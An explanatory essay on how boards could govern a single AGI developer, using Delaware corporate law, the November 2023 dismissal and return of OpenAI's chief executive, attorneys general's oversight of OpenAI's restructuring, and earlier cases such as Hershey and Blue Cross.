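# Governing boards for a single AGI developer, and the lessons of board failures elsewhere

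## What a board does and how it can be overridden

A board of directors is the group that holds final legal authority over an organisation. Companies, charities, universities, central banks and many government agencies have boards, though the members may be called trustees, governors or commissioners. Directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them, but seldom run the organisation themselves. The chief executive and a team of senior managers (together, the leadership) run it from day to day.

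Company law has long dealt with the problem of whether a board can in practice overrule the leadership it appoints. The problem has taken a new form now that several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. If one organisation ended up building AGI without serious rivals, its board might be the main human check on its leaders.

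Rules for boards depend on where a company is incorporated. Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, as are the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* provisions, the board manages a company's business or directs those who do. A majority of the directors makes a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. On a board of seven, four directors can hold a valid meeting and three of them can dismiss the chief executive, unless the company's own rules require more. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so a chief executive who also sits on the board can block that route.

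Besides hiring and firing executives, a start-up's board approves the budget, pay and stock options, and weighs in on long-term choices such as selling the company (Fan and Nguyen, 2025, *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*). Investors in young companies commonly insist on board seats so they can influence these decisions. A few of the largest steps, such as a merger, generally also need a stockholder vote.

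Directors answer to whoever elects them. In an ordinary company that means the stockholders, who can remove any director, with or without a reason, by a majority of the votes. A charter can slow this down by splitting the board into three classes. Only a third of the seats then come up for election each year, so a new majority owner needs two annual meetings to replace most of the directors. Stockholders can remove a director from a board split this way only for cause, meaning misconduct or something similar, unless the charter says otherwise. A charter can also reserve seats for one class of stock, and then only that class can remove those directors without cause.

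### Directors' duties

Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to use their power loyally and carefully for someone else's benefit or for a stated purpose. *The Delaware Way*, an explanation of the law on the state's website, divides this into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.

The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves of whatever is material to a decision and to read management's reports critically. A court will consider how long they had to review the papers and whether they took expert advice, but it will intervene only for gross negligence, meaning a drastic departure from what a careful person would do. A company's charter may also exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness. The law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on what the company's officers tell them, which suits part-time directors but gives them little legal reason to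 look for other sources.

The duty of loyalty forbids directors from serving themselves, for example by pushing through an unfair deal in which they have an interest or by taking unreasonable steps to keep their seats. It also forbids them from having the company break the law for profit. This creates a duty of oversight, which requires directors to make a good-faith effort to see that the company has systems for obeying the law and to watch whether senior managers follow them. No charter can waive damages for disloyalty. Directors of an AI developer could face a claim for ignoring reports of illegal conduct, but it is much less clear that they would face one for ignoring a dangerous but lawful experiment, because the duty of oversight focuses on legality.

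The business judgment rule limits how closely courts review a board's decisions. If most of the directors have no conflicting interest, and they decided in good faith and with due care, a court will not second-guess the decision, even if it turned out badly. If most of them have a conflict, they may lose that protection, and must then generally show that the deal was entirely fair to the company. Under the rule, directors do not have to persuade a judge that they were right to dismiss a popular chief executive or to keep a reckless one.

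### Who appoints the directors, and who can sue them

A duty is worth little if nobody can sue over a breach. Who has standing, the right to bring a particular claim, varies a good deal with the kind of organisation.

In an ordinary company, stockholders hold the rights to elect, remove and sue directors, as Anthropic noted in 2023 when it explained its own, different structure. A stockholder who believes that the directors have harmed the company can bring a derivative suit, which is a suit on the company's behalf, but customers, neighbours and the general public cannot bring such a suit.

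A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are both PBCs. The form does not by itself give the public a vote or a legal claim. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* provisions, a director owes no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders who together hold at least 2% of the shares can sue over how directors strike the balance. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. In an unlisted company worth $100 billion, they would need a stake of about $2 billion. They would then have to show that the decision was uninformed or self-interested, or that no person of sound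 judgment would approve it. The statute sets no weights for the three interests. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) observe in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that directors could give profit a third of the total weight, or a fifth. Anthropic thought the form insufficient because it permits directors to consider the public without making them accountable to it.

Charities have no stockholders. Some have voting members, but often the directors choose their own successors, and then nobody outside the board can vote it out. Charities are supposed to benefit the public, but members of the public generally cannot sue, so English common law had the Crown's senior lawyer, the attorney general, act for them. American states have kept this arrangement, as The ALI Adviser explains in an extract from a draft restatement of charity law. A state attorney general can investigate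 a charity, demand documents and go to court, but cannot override the directors' judgment on matters within their discretion, including the choice of new directors.

In California a charity's directors can sue as well, and the state's Supreme Court has made that right harder to defeat. Debra Turner, a director of the Conrad Prebys Foundation, sued her four fellow directors in May 2017 over a settlement with the founder's son. That November the four nominated one another for re-election, and nobody nominated her. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), Chief Justice Guerrero held for a unanimous court that Turner could continue the case, because otherwise directors accused of wrongdoing could end a lawsuit by voting out the director who brought it. A stockholder who sells their shares during a derivative suit does not get this protection in California.

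These forms can be stacked. Under nonprofit control, a charity's board appoints and removes the directors of a business. Eldar and Ørberg, in *The Anatomy of Nonprofit Control of Business Enterprise* (2026), find two main reasons for this arrangement. Some nonprofits control a business for its income, as the foundations behind Novo Nordisk, Rolex and Ikea do. Others do it to hold the business to a social purpose, as OpenAI's nonprofit did before a restructuring in 2025. A foundation that wants income has much the same goal as any outside investor, but one with a social purpose may have to make decisions that lose investors money.

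Fried and Reiter call directors or trustees in that last position "mission guardians". Investors did not choose them, and they can override investors to protect a stated mission. Fried and Reiter know of only three firms that have combined such guardians with profit-seeking investors and a mission sharply at odds with profit (OpenAI, Anthropic and the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's), and they think the combination can damage the mission as well as the investment. In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, Hwang and Lund (2025) are more hopeful about nonprofit business in general. They find that such businesses survive and even thrive in many industries without shareholders in control. Both views could be right if most of those businesses never face a serious conflict between mission and investors. An AGI developer's board would exist largely to handle that conflict, though Fried and Reiter's three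 firms are a small sample.

Public commissions, the boards that head many government agencies, have no investors. In the United States the president nominates the members and the Senate confirms them. Congress long let the president dismiss many commissioners only for stated reasons such as neglect of duty, and not over policy, a protection called for-cause removal. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ended that protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), by six votes to three. The president can probably now dismiss members of dozens of similar bodies at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, kept their protection in a separate ruling the same day. The FTC decision rested on the commission's "executive power", such as issuing binding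 rules and bringing cases, and the Court declined to define the limits of that term. A commission that built AI and regulated nobody might conceivably not hold such power. A person or company harmed by a commission's order can usually ask a court to review the order, but a commission has no stockholders who could sue its members for neglecting their work.

### A developer without rivals

A single AGI developer would be the only organisation building the most capable AI, either because the law kept others out or because others had fallen too far behind. It could be private, national or multinational, and its charter might say that its directors owed their duties to humanity or to a group of member states. Several writers have already proposed boards for such a developer, but none exists yet. Fried and Reiter list Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX/xAI and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek as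 catching up with OpenAI, or perhaps already past it.

The board of a single AGI developer would matter more than an ordinary board because there would be fewer other restraints on the leadership. When an ordinary company's managers do badly, customers leave for rivals and the share price falls, sometimes before the directors notice anything wrong. A single developer's customers would have no other supplier of comparable AI. If the chief executive told the directors that a safety test was impractical, they could not point to a competitor that ran it. The share price, if there was one, would be a poor guide to how well the managers were doing, since a monopoly can make a lot of money while taking risks with other people's lives.

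Even strong competition does little to protect outsiders. Anthropic said it changed its own governance for this reason, because customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract with the company and cannot charge it for harm. The larger the possible harm to outsiders, the less the usual corporate arrangements can do for them. This is an argument for giving the board a source of authority other than the stockholders when a developer's mistakes could affect everyone.

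A lack of rivals would also make some of the board's decisions more effective. Fried and Reiter warn that when a company with mission guardians gives up a profitable project for its mission, companies without such guardians rush to take it up, and that engineers can carry abandoned work to another firm. If a single developer's board halted a project, the project would be much more likely to stay halted, provided the leadership obeyed.

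### Five questions

A board can have full legal authority to give an order and still be overridden. Failure on any one of five points may be enough to cause this. The examples here are invented.

1. Who picks and removes the directors? *A board votes to delay a new model, and the founder, who holds 60% of the votes, replaces all the directors over the weekend.*
2. What can the directors learn without leadership's help? *A board approves a release on the strength of a safety summary from which the chief executive's office has cut the one failed test.*
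3. Do staff and funders follow the board's decisions? *A board dismisses the chief executive, and the engineers refuse to work for anyone else.*
4. Who can enforce the directors' duties? *Directors who are hoping for jobs with the company's largest customer wave through a reckless launch, and the only people with standing to sue are stockholders who profit from it.*
5. Who can change the rules? *The board of an international project vetoes a launch, and the member states amend the treaty that gave it the veto.*

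These questions apply to every case that follows, whether the board in it governs an AI laboratory, an ice-cream maker or a central bank.

Charters and statutes largely settle who appoints the directors, who can sue them and who can amend the rules, but it is harder to tell from these documents whether people will obey the board. A resolution dismissing a chief executive may take legal effect at once, but it has little practical effect unless someone agrees to take the job, the engineers keep working and the funders keep paying. Any of them can refuse, and each has to guess what the others will do. A deputy who expects the staff to side with the old chief executive has good reason to decline the post, and news of that refusal gives the staff more reason to resist.

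OpenAI's directors used their formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and he was back within five days. *Artificial Intelligence*, part of a 2025 *Harvard Law Review* survey, attributes his return to Microsoft, which was both investor and supplier, and to a workforce that the company could not replace. Those employees could threaten to leave because Microsoft had offered them jobs. If there were only one AGI developer, its employees would have no rival to join, but they could still threaten to stop work, and the board would have nowhere else to find people who knew how to run the systems.

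## OpenAI in November 2023: a dismissal reversed in five days

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity to develop AI for humanity's benefit without needing to earn a return. The directors soon found that donations would not cover the cost. In 2019 they moved the business into a subsidiary that could take investors' money, starting with $1 billion from Microsoft. The charity's board kept full control of the subsidiary.

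The subsidiary was a capped-profit company, so investors and employees could receive profits only up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in. Anything above that would go to the charity. By 2023 Microsoft owned 49% of the company and had committed up to $13 billion to it, but had no seat on the board. Every investor received a notice advising them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation" and warning that the mission came before profit. Fried and Reiter conclude that the directors owed investors nothing, and apparently had only to pursue the charity's mission of building AGI that is safe and benefits everyone. Investors could not vote the directors out, because the directors elected one another.

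Six people sat on the board in November 2023. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Brockman, the president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity. They were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

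Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had left the board earlier that year, and the remaining directors had not replaced them. Sutskever later testified in a deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but it had not seemed feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", and the departures produced one. The three independent directors could not outvote the three insiders, but with Sutskever they had four votes out of six.

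### The five days

At noon on Friday 17 November, Altman joined a video call with every director except Brockman and learned that he was losing both his job and his board seat. The board also removed Brockman as chair and announced that he would stay on as president, but he resigned within hours, as Fortune (2023) reported that day. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the dismissal, with no examples. The directors had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this made it harder for them to do their job.

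Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman said she was the only senior manager who had known of the dismissal beforehand, according to Fan and Nguyen. Microsoft had a few minutes' notice. It publicly promised to work with the new leadership while privately pressing for Altman's return. Other investors, led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, also pressed for his return. Thrive was preparing to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt.

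OpenAI's senior managers joined Altman in negotiating his return with the directors, and told them that OpenAI would not survive without him. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One director answered that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever later identified the speaker as Toner and said he had disagreed with her. He also recalled that the directors talked to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. He opposed the merger and thought the other directors were much more favourable to it, but the talks ended almost at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

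Fortune (2023) reported that Murati, too, moved to rehire Altman. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. The directors told staff in a memo that dismissing Altman had been "the only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI". Late that night Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead its new AI research team.

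On Monday more than nine in ten OpenAI employees signed a letter to the board (about 700 of 770, or nearly 670 of 700 according to Fan and Nguyen). They threatened to move to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and then resigned, and said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. They wrote that the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI, and rejected the argument that the company was moving too fast to be safe. They also wanted the board to include Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter, and Hurd, who had left it earlier that year. Murati signed the letter, as did Sutskever, who had helped to dismiss Altman three days earlier and now said publicly that he regretted it.

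The two sides settled late on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president, at first without board seats. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, Taylor became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. In messages to staff on 29 November, Altman and Taylor confirmed that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer on the board and that the directors would commission an independent review. Altman wrote that OpenAI had not lost a single employee or customer.

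Altman regained his board seat in March 2024. Sutskever and Murati later left to start companies that could compete with OpenAI, which is one reason Fried and Reiter think the directors set back their own cause.

### The directors' reasons

Much of what the public knows about the directors' reasons comes from Musk's lawsuit against Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft, which alleged that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity. The case went to trial in the spring of 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on his allegations, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). The trial produced a good deal of sworn testimony about Altman's conduct in 2023 but no finding on who was right.

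In her first account, soon after the crisis, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the aim had been to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission, and that the problem was a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety. She also accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman, Fortune (2023) reported in December. At the trial, she described "a pattern of behavior" with no single cause, involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to board oversight, according to Fortune (2026).

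Some of the pattern concerned things a board would expect to hear from its chief executive. The directors learned of ChatGPT's release only after it had happened. In the winter of 2022, Altman told them that a safety board run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new features of GPT-4, then the company's most advanced model, when it had approved only one. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarises that episode from reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal.

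Sutskever made the fullest case, in a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said in his deposition that the three independent directors had asked him for the memo, and that he thought the right response was to dismiss Altman. He sent it only to them, in a disappearing email. Sutskever said that if Altman knew about the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear". He wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

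The memo was poorly checked. Most of its screenshots and several of its stories came from Murati. Sutskever did not check those stories with the people in them, because it "didn't occur to" him, and he did not know whether the other directors had spoken to the people he suggested. He said he had since learned how much first-hand knowledge matters in such cases.

Murati testified in 2026 that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, and that he was "creating chaos" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said that Altman had once told her, wrongly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that when a lawyer asked whether she thought Altman had been telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever's memo appears to describe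 the same episode. In 2023 the directors knew of it second-hand, from someone who had not spoken to the lawyers.

Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley all testified that Altman had lied to them or misled them. They are not four independent sources, because Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and three of the four had voted for the dismissal. Murati and Sutskever also ran rival companies by the time of the trial. But Sutskever still held a stake in OpenAI that he valued at about $7 billion (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*), which gave him a strong financial reason not to damage the company.

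Accounts differ on whether safety played a part in the dismissal. Fried and Reiter, relying largely on press reports, think the directors acted at least partly because they feared Altman was releasing products too hastily. Toner denied that in 2023. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he included safe AGI among those goals, according to 97.9 WEVE. These accounts may be closer than they sound, because if a chief executive tells the directors that a safety check took place when it did not, they cannot judge how safe the product is, even if it turns out to be harmless. They could reasonably describe that as a problem of trust.

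### The WilmerHale review and Altman's side

The new board asked Taylor and Summers to oversee the review, and in December 2023 they hired the law firm WilmerHale. Its lawyers conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024, but OODA Loop (2024) noted that the company did not publish the report itself.

Some of the findings favour the old board. The lawyers concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion and that its public statement had accurately described its decision and reasons. Taylor told reporters the review also found that the directors had acted in good faith. They had expected the dismissal to ease problems among OpenAI's managers and did not foresee that it would destabilise the company.

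Other findings favour Altman. The lawyers found that his conduct did not require the board to remove him, and that the directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. The lawyers also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances, or what it had told investors and customers.

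The finding that Altman's conduct did not require removal reveals fairly little about that conduct, since a board can dismiss a chief executive without proof of misconduct. OpenAI's summary does not establish whether Altman had misled the directors. Taylor and Summers also owed their seats to the settlement that brought Altman back, although Sutskever, when asked under oath, said he had no reason to doubt their independence.

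At the trial Altman said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings and had returned, at the board's invitation, because he cared about the mission and the people, California Insider reported. Musk's lawyer pressed him on his conditions for returning, which the lawyer described as removing the old board and choosing a new one with the approval of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive. When the lawyer told Altman that the four witnesses had called him a liar or a deceiver, Altman said he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice.

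Altman has a good case on procedure. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience "in board matters". A hearing might have shown that some of the contradictions in the memo were honest confusion, or that Murati had misread them. But it would have given Altman time, and on a board of six he needed to win back only one director to prevent the dismissal. Sutskever changed his mind within three days of the vote, so the vote might not have happened if Altman had heard the charges a week earlier.

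### The dismissal was never overturned

Altman came back because the directors agreed to rehire him and most of them agreed to leave. Investors had no vote to reverse the dismissal, no court set it aside, and no judge ruled on Kwon's claim that the directors were neglecting their duty. A board that had every reason to defend Altman's return commissioned the one legal review, and even its lawyers found that the old directors had the power to dismiss him.

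The board had four members after Friday's call, so when Sutskever changed sides on Monday, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley could still outvote him. On paper, they could have kept Shear in his post for as long as they liked. But if the signatories had carried out their threat to resign, Shear would have had about 70 employees left.

OpenAI's structure was strong on the first and last of the five questions. The directors chose one another, and no investor or manager could change the rules without their consent. They failed on the third question, because staff and funders did not follow their decision.

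### Why staff and funders did not follow

There are at least five explanations for this. They are hard to separate because everything happened in the same few days, but some fit the evidence better than others.

Poor communication, which many people blame for the board's defeat, was probably not the main problem, because two people who knew the evidence also signed the letter. Murati had supplied much of that evidence, and Sutskever had written it up in a 52-page memo. The board gave its staff only one sentence about candour, and most of them had no way of knowing that the memo existed. A fuller explanation might have won over some of them, but it would probably also have exposed Murati as the source while she was running the company. The best test would compare employees who learned what was in the memo during those five days with colleagues who did not. If the first group signed just as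 readily, better communication would not have saved the board.

A second possibility is that the board had not prepared a successor. It had chosen Murati and declared its "utmost confidence" in her on the first day, but she was not committed to the dismissal, even though Sutskever told the court that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". Shear was no more committed, and wrote that he was "deeply pleased" when Altman returned, as Fortune (2023) reported. A chief executive who was determined to stay might have persuaded enough managers to stay too, and so kept the company working. The messages between Murati and the other managers on Friday night and Saturday would help establish whether they refused to work under her before she sided with Altman. If they did, a firmer successor would have met the same refusal. If she sided with him first, the choice of successor mattered a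 great deal.

The staff also had money at stake, because they owned part of the company and the sale to Thrive would have let them turn some of their shares into cash. Fried and Reiter cite a *Harvard Law Review* note that calls employees paid in equity "superstakeholders", who will care more about profit than about a social mission. Moving to Microsoft could have left those shares worth very little, so employees had good reason to threaten to go and to hope they would never have to. But loyalty to Altman, or fear of being left behind, could also explain why nine in ten signed. Sutskever, who had a large stake, said he was not concerned that weekend about losing it. A list of signatories with their shareholdings would help show how much money mattered. If it was the main motive, recent recruits with little to sell should have signed less often than long-serving staff.

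Microsoft's leverage is easier to assess, because the order of events is known. By Saturday, before Microsoft had announced any jobs, there were already reports that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the board was still holding out. It gave way two days after Microsoft's announcement and a day after a letter that relied on it. Microsoft's offer therefore cannot explain how the revolt began, but it may well explain why the directors could not wait for the revolt to pass. Thrive and the other investors wanted the same outcome but had no jobs to offer, and they had not moved the board alone. Altman later thanked Microsoft's leaders for being "ready to welcome all of us" if the main goal failed, which suggests that he saw the move as a fallback. There is no count of how many employees were prepared to resign before Sunday night. If most already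 were, the offer made less difference than it seems.

The last explanation is that the board was too small and too divided. A larger board might have included someone who had been through a contested dismissal. Sutskever worked with the employees every day and still misjudged them, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. Experienced directors might have spoken to Microsoft and the senior managers first, although anyone they told could have warned Altman. But a larger board might never have dismissed him, since Sutskever was waiting for the board to shrink. If division had been decisive, the board should have lost its majority, and it did not. A record of what D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley each argued between Monday's letter and Tuesday's settlement would show whether one of them gave way before the others.

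I tentatively think the senior managers mattered more than Microsoft in the reversal, because they were demanding Altman's return before Microsoft had offered anyone a job, and the board had no one else who could run the company. Microsoft's offer then made it much more dangerous for the directors to wait. Better communication, a committed successor or a more experienced board might have helped with the managers, but it is harder to see what any of these could have done about Microsoft.

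## Attorneys general and courts: Hershey, Blue Cross and OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI's charity exists for the public's benefit, but nobody represented the public in the negotiations of November 2023. That is legally the job of the state attorney general, who acts for a charity's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI deals with two attorneys general because it is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California.

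An attorney general can object to a charity's plan, sue its directors, or agree not to oppose the plan if the charity accepts conditions. Only a court can stop a deal, but an objection can be enough to make it fall through, because investors dislike putting money into a company if a judge may later undo the transaction. A charity in a hurry therefore has good reason to bargain.

### Two precedents

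Milton Hershey, who founded the chocolate company, gave control of it to a trust that funds a school for children in need. By 2002 the trust held about 77% of the votes in Hershey Foods, and more than half of the trust's money was invested in the company. The trustees wanted to spread the risk, so in July they put the company up for sale. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was also running for governor, went to court to stop them, mainly because of what a sale could do to the town of Hershey and its workers. On 4 September a county judge barred the trustees from agreeing to a sale while the case continued. The chewing-gum maker Wrigley offered about $12.5 billion, and Nestlé and Cadbury jointly offered about $10.5 billion, but on 17 September the trustees voted ten to seven to keep the company.

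Fisher beat the trustees within two months, but it is doubtful whether he helped the school. Klick and Sitkoff (2008), in *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, used movements in Hershey's share price to estimate that the failed sale cost stockholders about $2.7 billion, including about $850 million for the trust. These figures leave out whatever the town would have lost from a sale. Pennsylvania's legislature evidently thought that mattered, because it passed a law that autumn telling trustees to take it into account. But Fisher's job was to represent the trust's beneficiaries, the schoolchildren, and the people who gained most were voters in and around Hershey.

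In the 1990s several Blue Cross health insurers that had operated for decades as nonprofits wanted to raise capital from investors. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Because the parent was still a nonprofit, it maintained that it owed nothing to charity. The state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, eventually disagreed. In 1996 the insurer's charitable value, about $3.2 billion, went to two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation. A similar reorganisation in Missouri led to years of litigation with state officials, including the attorney general, and a settlement that created another foundation in 2000.

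Some critics wanted similar treatment for OpenAI. An opinion piece in CalMatters (2025), a California news site, urged that the company's charitable assets go to a fully independent nonprofit. But the Blue Cross foundations received money and no lasting say in how WellPoint treated its customers. That may be tolerable for a health insurer, which the state regulates anyway, but OpenAI's charity was supposed to control how AGI gets built, and no endowment could make up for losing that control.

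### The December 2024 plan and the retreat

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. On 6 December the office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to OpenAI. According to The Markup (2025), the office cited OpenAI's founding documents, under which its assets are "irrevocably dedicated to its charitable purpose", and asked how OpenAI planned to transfer those assets and what they were worth.

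The plan OpenAI announced three weeks later looked much like a Blue Cross conversion. A public benefit corporation would run and control the business, while the charity would hire its own staff and work on health care, education and science. The charity would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. Press reports put its stake at about $30 billion. That was 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation, according to *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a group of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee.

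In February 2025 investors led by Musk offered $97 billion for control of OpenAI, according to Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk ran a competitor and was already suing, so he may not have expected to succeed, but the bid made $30 billion look low. Bonta's office declined to join his lawsuit that spring. Charities and community groups also urged Bonta to act, arguing in a petition published by the San Francisco Foundation that he had the power to investigate OpenAI's transactions and enforce the charitable trust on its assets.

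On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave way and agreed that the charity would keep control of the new company, although the caps on investors' profits would go. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of Californian civic groups, claims some of the credit for pushing Bonta to investigate, and Musk's lawsuit also threatened the plan. The credit is hard to divide, but the attorneys general were probably decisive, because they could demand documents and could sue without a fight over standing. In a letter to Bonta ten days after the change, OpenAI (2025) still denied breaching what it called a "purported charitable trust".

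### The October 2025 agreements

On 27 and 28 October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object to the revised plan, in return for about 20 commitments.

The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, through special Class N shares. Under the terms that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed, these shares give the Foundation the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the business or issue more Class N shares. With some exceptions, it also needs approval to create any other shares that vote in director elections. The company's directors may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security, and a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release.

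The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a material weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Bonta's office can hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense. Members of one Foundation committee must be available to meet with the office twice a year, and the company's senior managers must be available every quarter. The San Francisco Superior Court resolves disputes.

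None of this gives an attorney general a veto. An attorney general who disliked a merger would have three weeks to talk OpenAI out of it or persuade a judge to stop it. The Foundation's board is also free to give up its Class N shares. That would presumably count as a change of control and so require notice, but the terms do not list it separately.

The attorneys general also wanted some of the Foundation's directors to serve the Foundation alone. The chair of the safety committee may not sit on the company's board, and the Foundation had a year to find a second director who does not. It appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The other nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. The Foundation can dismiss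 the company's directors, but nine of the eleven people voting would be voting on their own seats. People who sit on both boards must take annual training in their separate duties, which seems a weak remedy. Not For Private Gain warns that if their first loyalty is to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors becomes "effectively meaningless".

### What the charity gave up

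The table follows Not For Private Gain's comparison of the old structure, the first plan and the outcome.

| | 2019 to October 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's control of the business | Full, down to management | Only a minority stockholder's votes | Appoints and can remove directors; approves safety and security decisions |
| Mission ahead of profit | Always | Not required | On safety and security only |
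| Charity's financial stake | Reportedly about 2% of the equity, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the charity | No special right | No special right |
| Attorneys general's reach | The whole business, through the charity | Only the separate charity | The charity's remaining powers and the agreed terms |

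The charity increased its stake in the company from about 2% to 26%, but lost its claim to all profits above the caps. In partial exchange, it received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Jennings hired the investment bank Moelis to analyse the deal. But OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant covers or the details of the old caps, so outsiders cannot tell whether the charity got a fair price.

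The claim to profits above the caps would have been worth most if AGI had made OpenAI enormously profitable, as it might make a developer without rivals. The charity also lost its right to govern AGI. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology no longer excludes AGI, an exclusion that had left open the possibility of not selling it at all if that was better for humanity. The charity therefore gave up two protections designed for a situation in which a single company builds AGI. The warrant would replace some of the money, but it pays out only if the company grows very fast. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could give the charity a reason to prefer speed when caution would be better for the public.

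The nonprofit kept control over safety decisions, which it would have lost under OpenAI's December 2024 plan. Experts told CalMatters that there were still many ways the company could end up directing the nonprofit, its nominal parent.

### Musk v. Altman

Musk wanted a court to rule on what the attorneys general had settled by negotiation. In the federal case he filed in August 2024, he argued that the $38 million he had given OpenAI created a charitable trust. He claimed that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had broken that trust by building a business out of the charity and had unjustly enriched themselves. The Daily Journal reported that his lawyer compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop takes over and sells the Picassos. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Musk asked for $150 billion to go to a charitable trust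 and for an end to the for-profit structure. He also wanted Altman off the board.

OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever. It argued that Musk had known this and was suing because he could not control the company himself, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

The case depended on whether Musk had sued within the three years allowed for a breach of trust claim. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up the for-profit subsidiary in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he did not know of it, until Microsoft's investment in 2023, which he said had removed the profit caps. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had twice refused to throw the case out for being filed too late, because the dates were a question of fact for the jury.

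On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot".

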